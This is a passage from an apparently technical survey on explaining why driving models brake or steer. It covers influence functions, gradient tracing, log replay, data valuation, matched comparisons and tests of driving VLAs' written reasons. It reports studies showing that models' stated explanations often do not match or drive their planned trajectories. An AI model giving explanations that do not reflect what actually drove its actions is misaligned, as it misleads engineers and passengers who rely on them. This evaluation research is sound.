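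*TraVEL* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested whether general-purpose video embeddings can distinguish similar-looking clips by how the ego vehicle moves. That is a good reason not to rely on images alone when tracing a braking decision. In *Large Language Model-Informed Geometric Trajectory Embedding for Driving Scenario Retrieval*, Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues (2025) train an encoder on trajectories without images. Their training measure uses the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point on one path and the nearest point on the other. This distance captures a path's shape better than its timing, so anyone using it to study braking should compare speeds as well.

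These methods are designed to find scenes that people would consider similar. Matuszka and colleagues tested theirs against human annotations. In NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, systems retrieve clips that match a written description, which may include a causal relationship such as one car braking because of another. The challenge has about 2,000 queries and more than 600 videos. If $R$ videos match a query, the main score is the fraction of those videos that appear in the first $R$ results. A system could score perfectly without revealing anything about why a driving model acted as it did.

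Resemblance is poor evidence of influence. If the training data contains 1,000 nearly identical recordings of cars stopping at this crossing, all will rank high, but the model would probably drive the same way if any one were removed. A scene that looks quite different may have mattered more, perhaps because the driver braked unusually hard and training on it changed weights that also control braking here. If the encoder is separate from the driving model, the search returns the same neighbours whichever model is driving.

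### Estimating the effect of one training scene

The direct way to measure a training scene's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and see whether the plan changes. This is rarely practical. KE:SAI's small model trains in just under a day, but testing 10,000 scenes one by one would take about 27 years on one machine.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Let $b(\theta)$ be the deceleration that a model with weights $\theta$ plans in the live scene. The influence of training scene $z$ on the braking is

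$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta b(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained weights, and the loss $L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how far the model's output for scene $z$ is from the driver's action. The gradients $\nabla_\theta L$ and $\nabla_\theta b$ describe how the loss and the braking change with each weight. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse makes the estimate larger in directions where changing the weights has little effect on that average loss.

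$\mathcal{I}(z)$ is the rate at which the braking changes as scene $z$ gets slightly more weight in training. With $n$ training scenes, removing $z$ is about the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the braking changes by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

Suppose the model has a single weight, which is how hard it brakes for a pedestrian. It learned from ten scenes in which drivers braked at 3 m/s² on average, so the weight is 3. In one of those scenes, the driver braked at 5 m/s². If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient for that scene is 3 − 5 = −2, and both $H$ and $\nabla_\theta b$ are 1. The influence is therefore 2, and the formula predicts that removing the scene would reduce the braking by 0.2 m/s². Retraining on the other nine scenes would reduce it by 0.22 m/s².

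The match is much less reliable for real networks. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain that the formula assumes training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. But engineers usually stop training earlier, and a deep network's loss has many minima. Zhu and Cangelosi cite two earlier studies in which influence functions disagreed with actual retraining. A common remedy is to replace $H$ with a related matrix and add a small constant along its diagonal, which keeps the inverse stable.

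The size of $H$ is another problem. For a model with 68 million weights, it would have about 4.6 quadrillion entries, so programs approximate the product they need without storing the matrix. One such method, LiSSA, typically needs hundreds or thousands of steps to get an accurate result.

Most studies measure a training scene's influence on the loss, where a positive value means that the scene made the prediction worse. To explain an action, it makes more sense to measure the scene's influence on the action itself. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) notes that the influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. One version in the paper uses how far a controller exceeds its safety limits. For a car, that could be how far it intrudes into the space around a pedestrian.

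They trained small controllers by imitation on six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and heating a building, and planted faulty demonstrations in the training data. Their combined score picked out the faulty demonstrations better than a standard influence function in 18 of 24 settings, tied in 2 and did worse in 4. Each setting had only three training runs, and some results varied widely. None of the tasks involved road traffic, and finding planted faults is easier to check than predicting how a plan would change if one ordinary scene were removed from the training data.

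### Following the training steps

Gradient tracing, known as TracIn, adds up how much a scene changed the output each time the model trained on it. For braking, the score is

$$T(z) = -\sum_{j:\,z\in B_j}\eta_j\,\nabla_\theta b(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_j),$$

where $B_j$ is the batch of scenes in training step $j$, $\theta_j$ stands for the weights just before that step, and $\eta_j$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, so a positive score means that training on $z$ made the model brake harder. In the example with one weight, a step on the 5 m/s² scene with a learning rate of 0.1 would add 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 m/s².

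Tracing avoids the Hessian, but it requires copies of the model saved during training. It also measures something slightly different from the effect of removing a scene from the training data. If the model could learn to stop at crossings from any of 1,000 similar scenes, tracing may give most of the credit to the ones it trained on first, even though it would have learned the same thing from the others. This is the same overdetermination problem that arises with objects.

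In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used tracing to study how a simulated highway driver learned to choose "slower" when close behind another vehicle. The driver learned by trying actions and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning). They used the log probability of choosing "slower" in that situation as $b$.

Early in training, the most influential records were mostly ones where slowing down had seemed better than average or another action had seemed worse, largely regardless of the traffic situation. The top records came from situations like the one being explained only in a middle phase. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. A search for similar scenes would therefore have missed much of what shaped the behaviour early on.

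Hu and colleagues scored only the records collected in each round of training. This was sensible because each update to a driver that learns from its own attempts also changes which records it collects next, and TracIn doesn't account for this. The problem doesn't arise when a driver learns by imitating a fixed set of recordings.

### Replaying a training log without the bad experiences

If a driver is simple enough, one can use a fixed log to compute the exact effect of removing training data. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a driver in the CARLA simulator that stores what it has learned in a table. Every 0.2 seconds, the driver looks up its current situation by seven features, such as speed, lateral position and distance to an object, and chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals.

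The table holds a value $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$. After each action during training, the driver updates that value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\gamma = 0.98$ makes later rewards count slightly less. If the drive ends, the update omits the term for the next situation.

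Irfan and colleagues logged every update and marked the "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They replayed the log in three ways. FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained table exactly. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties.

With invented numbers, suppose an action has a value of 40, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the car leaves the road, which ends the drive with a penalty of 100. Ignoring any other reward, FULL lowers the value to 40 + 0.1 × (−100 − 40) = 26. SKIP leaves it at 40. NEUTRALIZE lowers it to 36, because the drive still ends and the car loses the rewards it would have earned later. Comparing the three results separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of leaving the road.

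Training had six stages, and the replays changed only the updates from the stage under test. For the full task, they covered just its last 1,200 episodes. That task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The table shows how many of 40 test starts ended at the goal:

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
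| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties hurt performance more than removing the experiences. Without its penalty, a dangerous action still earns a reward for progress, so the driver may learn to prefer it. But most failures were road departures, so the drop in the pedestrian stage doesn't show that the driver stopped yielding to pedestrians.

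The collapse in the full task is less conclusive than it looks. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates replayed for that stage, and Irfan and colleagues didn't try removing the same number of ordinary updates. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from how many updates they changed. The two best actions also often had nearly equal values, with a median gap of 0.009, so a small change could reverse many choices.

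Their explanations of individual decisions are more useful for attribution. They took situations shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed in which FULL would have acted differently, and searched for the smallest group of bad experiences behind FULL's choice. In 46 of 47 such decisions, removing a group or its penalties made FULL choose the failing driver's action. A single experience was enough in 25 of them.

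In one case, FULL scored steering left and braking 6.14 points higher than driving straight on with the throttle. The search traced this to one update from episode 435, when driving straight on had taken the car off the road. Skipping that update changed the margin to −1.49, reversing the ranking. Removing only its penalty reduced the margin to 0.48. So the penalty accounted for 5.66 of the 7.63-point change, and the rest of the experience for 1.97.

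Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice, but this is a weak check because most updates in a table affect other situations. Removing ordinary experiences with the failing action in the same situation was a harder test. It changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences, so the bad experiences were not always the only ones responsible.

Irfan and colleagues also let FULL take over from the failing driver at nine of these decisions. FULL reached the goal in three and took over too late to stay on the road in the other six. Without the relevant bad experiences, it reached the goal in none of the nine.

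The replay is exact only for a fixed log, because a driver retrained without episode 435 would have tried different actions afterwards. The method also doesn't extend directly to a neural network, where one update changes the output in many situations at once. Irfan and colleagues suggest using their exact results to check approximate methods, which may be the best use of those results.

### Valuing training scenes for a particular planner

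In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied influence estimates to neural planners that use camera images, to decide which of 208,413 simulated demonstrations to add to a planner's real training data.

Their method first estimates how much each demonstration $i$ would help the planner match the reference trajectory in each of a set of separate real scenes $j$:

$$g_{ij}\approx\phi_j^\top\,\hat G^{-1}\phi_i.$$

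The symbols $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are loss gradients, compressed by a random projection to make them manageable. The matrix $\hat G$, which takes the place of the Hessian, comes from the gradients of real training scenes. A positive $g_{ij}$ means that giving demonstration $i$ more weight should reduce the planner's loss in scene $j$. The demonstration's overall value is

$$\psi_i=\sum_j A_j\,g_{ij},$$

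where $A_j$ is positive if the planner drove better than its average in scene $j$ and negative if it drove worse. The driving score, EPDMS, combines safety, progress and comfort.

Because of the weighting, a demonstration can have a negative value even if it reduces the loss in every scene. If it reduces the loss by 0.2 in a scene with $A_j$ = 1 and by 0.5 in a scene with $A_j$ = −1, its value is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. So $\psi_i$ doesn't simply measure how much a demonstration would help in scenes where the planner drives badly.

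To test the values, Xu and colleagues sorted the demonstrations into five equal groups and retrained a planner called DiffusionDrive five times, leaving out a different group each time. The planner scored 84.31 when trained on all the demonstrations.

| Group removed | Change in EPDMS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 |
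| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 |
| Second highest | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 |
| Highest values | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 |

The rank correlation between value and change was −0.90, as hoped, but this is weak evidence because there were only five groups (exact two-sided p = 0.083). Each group also contained more than 41,000 demonstrations, so the test doesn't show that the value of any one demonstration is accurate.

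The values did help choose training data. On the NavTest test set, DiffusionDrive scored 84.8 when trained on real data alone, 85.5 with all the simulated demonstrations added, 85.7 with a random quarter of them, and 88.3 with the quarter with the highest values. On the harder NavHard test, the scores were 27.9, 31.3, 29.2 and 32.9, in the same order.

Xu and colleagues then calculated the values separately for three planners. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11. Of the demonstrations in the top quarter for at least one of any two planners, about 15% were in the top quarter for both, compared with about 14% expected by chance. They conclude that a demonstration's value depends on the planner, which is another reason not to infer influence from resemblance. Noisy estimates would also produce low correlations, so repeating the calculation on a second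 training run of the same planner would help separate these explanations.

PAD is designed to select data, but its first formula could be adapted to explain a decision. With $\phi_j$ replaced by the gradient of the planned braking in the live scene, the formula would estimate which training scenes made that braking harder or softer. PAD's estimates cover only the part of the network that produces the trajectory, so they would omit any effect a training scene had on, for example, how the network detects a pedestrian.

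### Comparing recorded scenes with and without a pedestrian

Recordings can also provide evidence about how a pedestrian affects the plan, without image editing. An engineer runs the driving model on many recorded scenes and compares how often it brakes with and without a pedestrian present. However, the scenes also differ in other ways.

Suppose there are 100 scenes with a pedestrian and 100 without. The car ahead is braking in 80 of the first hundred but in only 20 of the second. All the numbers are invented:

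| Car ahead | With a pedestrian, model brakes in | Without a pedestrian, model brakes in |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 72 of 80 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Not braking | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All scenes | 74 of 100 (74%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The raw difference is 53 percentage points, which makes the pedestrian look like a major cause. Matching compares only scenes in which the car ahead is doing the same thing. The difference is then 5 points when that car is braking and 5 points when it isn't. In general, the matched difference is

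$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big[P(\text{brake}\mid\text{pedestrian},x)-P(\text{brake}\mid\text{no pedestrian},x)\big],$$

where $x$ describes the matched conditions and $P(x)$ is the share of scenes in which they hold. Half of the 200 scenes have a braking car ahead, so the sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 points. The other 48 points come from pedestrians appearing more often in scenes where the car ahead was braking.

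The 5 points are the pedestrian's effect only if the engineer has measured and matched every confounder. Suppose 60% of the pedestrian scenes are at marked crossings, compared with 10% of the others, whatever the car ahead is doing. If the crossing's stripes alone raise the chance of braking by 10 points, they account for (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5 points, and the pedestrians may have no effect.

Comparable scenes must also exist. If the car ahead was braking in every pedestrian scene, no scene would show what the model does for a pedestrian when the road ahead is clear. Matching on more features makes comparable scenes harder to find, since ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. Scenes could instead be matched by the distance between their embeddings, but the embedding must leave out the pedestrian. Otherwise, the closest match for a scene with a pedestrian will usually be another scene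 with a pedestrian.

Even with good matches, 200 scenes are too few here. The standard error of the 5-point difference is about 5.6 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or 15 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 6,000 scenes with the same proportions.

Whether to match on the car ahead at all depends on why it was braking. If it was braking for a red light, and pedestrians tend to cross at red lights, matching removes a misleading association. But if it was braking for the pedestrian, the 5 points measure only the pedestrian's direct effect. The recordings may not show why it braked.

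The matched difference is an average over many scenes, so it can't show how much the pedestrian affected the decision in the live scene. An average of 5 points could mean that a pedestrian makes the model slightly more likely to brake in every scene, or that the pedestrian is decisive in one scene out of 20 and irrelevant in the rest.

### From training scenes to a region

No published system or patent appears to match a live scene to training data in order to attribute an action to a region. The closest patent is probably General Motors' *Explainable learning system and methods for autonomous driving* (Palanisamy and Mudalige, 2021). It also aims to explain a vehicle's driving actions, but it begins with a representation of the vehicle's state built from its combined sensor data. The following procedure is assembled here from separate methods, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole:

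1. Save the live scene and the planned braking.
2. Use an influence function or gradient tracing to find the training scenes that did most to increase that braking.
3. Check which objects are more common in those scenes than in similar training scenes with little influence.
4. Run the model on matched recordings with and without each of those objects.
5. Remove the object from the live scene and run the model again.

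If 18 of the 20 most influential scenes contain a pedestrian at the kerb, compared with 6 of 20 similar scenes with little influence, the pedestrian is worth testing. This difference is not yet an attribution, because the influence scores apply to whole scenes, and those 18 may also contain red lights. Only the last step tests whether the pedestrian affects this plan. If the braking stays the same without the pedestrian, and no other object would have been enough to cause it, the pedestrian's score should be zero, however many of the influential training scenes contain one.

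An engineer who needs only the attribution could therefore start with the last step. Searching the training data is more useful afterwards, if the vehicle turns out to have braked for a bad reason such as a shadow. The search can suggest which recordings led the model to do this, and the engineer can correct them or add others before training the next version.

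## Reasons the driving model states in words

In the running example, a driving VLA might write "slow down for the car ahead" along with its plan. This attributes the braking to an object without masks, edited images or training records. Writing the text takes time, but far less than running a removal test on every object. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that about 40 tokens took 70 of the 99 milliseconds spent on one plan. However, the sentence may be largely unrelated to the plan.

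### From captions to text that comes before the plan

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the driving network, from rationalizations, which only justify an action afterwards. Their driving network used an attention map over dashboard camera images to predict acceleration and changes of course. A second network described the action and gave a reason for it, such as a red light. To tie the reason to the driving, they either made the second network use the driving network's attention map or gave it its own map and penalised differences between the two. They also trained a version without this link, which produced rationalizations.

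The reasons came from BDD-X, a dataset of 77 hours of driving. People watched the videos as if they were driving instructors, described about 26,000 actions and gave a reason for each. Kim and colleagues asked three judges to rate the generated reasons for 250 video clips. A majority of the judges accepted 66.0% of the reasons from the version with similar maps, 62.4% from the version with a shared map and 64.0% from the version with no link. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the link made no clear difference. The judges could not know what had influenced the driving network. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even the reasons in BDD-X are rationalizations, because observers wrote them rather than the drivers.

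In *Explainable Object-Induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yiran Xu and colleagues trained one network to predict the action and choose reasons for it from a fixed list of 21. A fixed list makes the reasons easy to score, but a network can get both the action and the reasons right without using the reasons to choose the action.

In these designs, the reason came after the action or alongside it. Driving VLAs such as Alpamayo write the reason first and pass it to the planning stage, so the text can influence the plan. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the text.

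### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

NVIDIA calls Alpamayo-R1's text a "chain of causation". Its researchers had found that the reasons in earlier driving datasets were often vague, mentioned things like sunny weather that had no bearing on the action, or referred to events that hadn't happened yet. They built each new training example in three steps:

1. List the things in the scene that may influence the driving decision, such as a pedestrian on the crossing, the colour of a traffic light or a speed bump. This list is open-ended.
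2. Choose the driving decision from a closed list. An example can have at most one of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead, and one of eight about steering, such as changing lanes or nudging sideways within the lane.
3. Combine the decision and the causes that led to it in a short piece of text.

If the vehicle braked, the example's reference moment is usually half a second before the braking began. Human annotators choose the causes from the two seconds of video before that moment, and watch the next six seconds only to label the decision. This stops them from attributing the braking to something that happened later. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled further examples in a similar way. The dataset has about 700,000 video segments.

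The procedure makes the reasons more specific, but the annotators still have to infer why the human driver acted. They also follow conventions, such as preferring the immediate cause to a background condition. If the ego vehicle isn't first in the queue at a red light, for example, they cite the stopped car ahead rather than the light. In the running scene, they would cite the slow car. A model that had learned this convention would write "slow down for the car ahead" even if removing the light changed its plan more than twice as much as removing the car, as in the first worked example.

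Training on these texts improved the driving. On difficult recordings, the average error of the best of six plans was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on trajectories alone. This improvement doesn't show that the plan in any one scene depends on the text. Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Xurui Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models could still plan well without it, and Song and colleagues suggested that the reasoning was a by-product.

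### Marking the object in the image

If there are several trucks in view, a sentence such as "yield to the truck" may not identify which one is meant. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tie each reason to a place in the image. They labelled 416,119 frames from Waymo's recordings of rare and difficult driving situations. In each frame, annotators with driving experience chose up to five things they would prioritise, ranked them by influence and clicked on them. A segmentation model turned the clicks into outlines. Language models then described how each object should affect the vehicle and wrote a rationale combining these effects into a driving decision.

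Bao and colleagues trained eight models on these labels to write the reasoning and give a point in the image for each object. Alpamayo-1.5 found 79% of the labelled objects, and 92% of its points for those objects fell inside the object's outline. Alpamayo-R1 found 62%, but only 40% of its points fell inside. So a model can name the right kind of object and still point to the wrong place.

The marks also seem to help with planning. Alpamayo-1.5's average error over five seconds was 2.94 metres after training on labels with the marks and 3.26 metres after training on a version without them.

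The labels reflect what an experienced driver would prioritise, not what affected a model's plan. Annotators had instructions to favour traffic signals and signs, nearby objects, moving objects and anything likely to enter the vehicle's path. A model could do fairly well by always pointing to the nearest moving object, even if its plan depended on something else.

Still, a reason is much easier to test when the model points to the object involved. Before Manalu and colleagues could remove the objects mentioned in Alpamayo's text, they had to extract each object's name, find the object with a detector and correct the outlines by hand. If the model points to a truck, an engineer can remove that truck and see whether the plan changes.

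### Changing the text and keeping the images

Manalu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the text matters. They studied four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. Each model wrote its reasoning as usual. The researchers then edited the text and had the model plan again from the edited version, with the same images, motion history and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

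- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right
- negating the decision with a template, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop
- replacing the decision with one from another scene

A plan may also shift because the wording is different, even if the meaning is the same. To account for this, they had a language model paraphrase the original text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If $c$ is the original text, $c_T$ the edited text and $c_P$ the paraphrase, the effect of the edit is

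$$\Delta_T = D\big(\tau(c_T),\tau(c)\big) - D\big(\tau(c_P),\tau(c)\big),$$

where $D$ is the ADE or FDE between two plans. Finally, they compared this effect with how far the plan moved when they blanked all the cameras. With Alpamayo-1.5, blank cameras moved the plan by an ADE of 3.28 metres, so an edit with an effect of 0.33 metres would score about 10%.

The table shows each effect as a percentage of the blank-camera effect, calculated from the published ADEs. DriveLM consists of labelled scenes from nuScenes, and PhysicalAI-AV is a collection of NVIDIA's own recordings.

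| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |

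Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This is less surprising for ORION, whose planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only when the decision was rewritten. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to every change of meaning. This newer model has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but had additional training by reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between its text and its plans.

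Yet deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its plan barely more than paraphrasing the text did. The model could apparently produce nearly the same plan from the images alone, although misleading text could push the plan off course. The images and the original text usually support the same plan, so removing one changes little, as in the overdetermination example with two crossing cars.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text and the action are only weakly coupled. How weak the link looks depends partly on what it is compared with, and blanking every camera is a very large change. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's plan by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, and its end point by 2.1 metres more. In the inpainting study by Panda and colleagues, removing a car moved the plan by less, an average of 0.35 metres, though they used the older Alpamayo 1 with only one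 working camera.

The averages also combine edits that call for very different changes. In the running scene, the braking vehicle's waypoints are 2.5, 4.0 and 4.5 metres ahead. If the new text is "continue at 6 m/s", a plan that followed it completely would have waypoints at 3, 6 and 9 metres, an ADE of 2.3 metres. If the text changes from keeping the lane to nudging half a metre left, a plan that followed it completely would have an ADE of no more than half a metre. An average of 0.64 metres therefore doesn't show how closely the model follows its text. Checking how often a plan based on "stop" stops would be more informative.

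### Removing the object the model mentioned

In a separate experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead of the text, painting out the object the text mentioned. The model then wrote a new text and made a new plan. The experiment covered 157 objects mentioned by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

None of the new texts treated the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the models mention objects because those objects are in the images, not just because certain phrases were common in training. But the trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

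Manalu and colleagues found these mismatches by inspecting the results and don't report how common they were. They also don't report how far the plans moved when the objects disappeared, which is the figure that matters most for attribution. A truck can affect the plan directly through the images even if the written words have no influence at all. The text would then be right about the truck, even though the model hadn't used the text to plan. Running both tests on the same scene would separate the possibilities:

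| | Removing the truck changes the plan | Removing the truck doesn't change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the text changes the plan** | The truck matters, perhaps partly through the text | The plan responds to the text, but there is no sign that the truck mattered |
| **Changing the text doesn't change the plan** | The truck matters, but the text is a by-product | There is no sign that either mattered |

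In the right-hand column, overdetermination may still be hiding the truck's influence.

### Comparing the stated direction with the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited outputs. For scenes where the text specified that the vehicle would move left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which the planned trajectory ended.

| Model and recordings | Stated direction matched | Share | Distance between median left and right end points |
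|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the end point no better than chance. ORION gave a definite direction too rarely to be included.

The lateral end point is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 64 metres at 10 m/s. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road curves about 64²/(2 × 500) ≈ 4 metres to the right over that distance. If the vehicle nudges half a metre left around a parked truck, it still ends up well to the right of its initial heading, and the test counts this as a contradiction. Even on a straight road, the vehicle may have returned to the middle of its lane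 by the end of the plan.

This probably affects Alpamayo more than AutoVLA. Alpamayo's list of decisions includes nudges, and both mismatches that Manalu and colleagues illustrate involve them. AutoVLA's left and right end points were typically 7 metres apart, which suggests turns or lane changes. Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from differences in the kinds of manoeuvre they described.

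A better test would give the model a "left" text and a "right" text in the same scene and compare the two plans. The shape of the road would affect both plans equally, so any consistent sideways difference between them would come from the text. Some of the edited texts already reverse the direction, so part of the test might not need new model runs.

AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation, because the model receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the trajectory can agree because both follow it. That would fit the editing experiment, in which edits that changed the text's meaning moved AutoVLA's plan by at most 10% of the blank-camera effect. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern, responding most strongly to changes of meaning but having the lowest agreement on direction, so agreement between text and trajectory doesn't measure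 how much the text influences the trajectory.

### Training a model to match its own words

Developers can reward a model for acting as its text describes. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA used a program that translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The model gets a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.

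NVIDIA tested this on a small version of the model. When training rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning's grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its consistency with the trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53. With the consistency reward added, the grade stayed at 4.5, consistency rose to 0.85, and the trajectory's average error fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (July 2026) extended this approach to the whole chain of reasoning in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action. To test whether the two occur together, they had an annotator compare 200 pairs of texts that Alpamayo wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse.

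They then trained their own planner, which writes a scene description, a justification and a named action before it outputs a trajectory. A second model, called Pinocchio, acts as a critic and estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the named action
- the named action and the trajectory
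- the justification and the trajectory

If $c_k$ is the critic's estimate for link $k$, the main part of the reward is

$$r = -\mathrm{ADE} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\log c_k,$$

where ADE is the distance from the human driver's trajectory. The logarithm makes a broken link expensive. If four links score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the sum is about −2.7, and the broken link accounts for −2.3 of it.

Foutter and colleagues tested the planner on about 20,000 scenarios recorded in Germany, after training it on American ones:

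| Training | All five links consistent | Justification matches trajectory | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for an accurate trajectory | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert example | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from the critic | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

The critic made the text and trajectory much more consistent, and the error was only slightly larger than when training rewarded accuracy alone. However, Google's Gemini both judged the results and wrote the labels used to train the critic. Gemini agreed with most human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link, so it is a reasonable judge. But the planner was trained with a critic that imitates Gemini's judgments, which may explain part of its four-point lead over the next-best method.

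To test the planners on rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with the critic responded appropriately in both text and trajectory, with the two causally aligned, in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. These counts are too small to show a real difference.

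When the trajectory and text are scored separately, the planner trained with the critic produced a trajectory appropriate to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes (about 21) but an appropriate written explanation in only 18.2% (about 12). In at least nine scenes, therefore, the planned motion was appropriate but the explanation was not. An engineer who relied on the text could have missed the hazard's influence in those scenes.

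Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model can choose a trajectory from the images and write a matching explanation. Their strictest definition of faithfulness would rule this out by requiring the images to affect the trajectory only through the text. That requirement is probably too strict for a driving model, because text such as "Yield to the pedestrian" doesn't give the distance to the crossing, and the planner has to get it from the images.

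A more realistic question is how much the text influences the plan. Repeating Manalu and colleagues' edits on the planner before and after its training with the critic would show whether training made its plans depend more on the text or only taught it to write text that matches its plans.

### Using a stated reason as a claim to test

The best argument for stated reasons is that they are specific enough to be shown to be wrong. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", anyone can check whether there is a pedestrian and whether the planned speed falls, without running the model again. An engineer can then remove the pedestrian and see whether the plan changes. A heat map with a bright patch near the kerb gives no reason this definite. Kim and colleagues add that passengers can understand a sentence without knowing how the system works.

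A written explanation can also cite the absence of an object, which a removal test cannot detect. For example, Kim and colleagues' model explained that the car was driving forward because there were no other cars in its lane. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a car to the lane and checking whether the vehicle slows down.

A model's stated reason is not evidence of what caused the vehicle's action unless someone has checked it. The models learned to write what an annotator or another language model would consider a good reason, so their explanations will usually sound right. AutoVLA's stated direction nearly always matched its trajectory, but changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the trajectory. A passenger who heard only the explanation could not notice this.

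These positions are compatible if engineers treat the model's stated reason as a claim to test. In the running example, the model writes "slow down for the car ahead", and removing the car changes the plan by an ADE of 0.47 metres. The claim is correct, but it omits the red light, which has a larger effect of 1.17 metres. Testing whether the named object contributed takes one extra run, but finding out whether it contributed most also requires testing the objects the model didn't mention.

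## When the model has learned the wrong cue

When a removal test correctly identifies a bad reason for braking, the model has learned the wrong cue. Models that imitate human drivers are prone to this mistake, called causal confusion, because some things that predict a driver's actions very well do not cause them.

### A light that predicts braking

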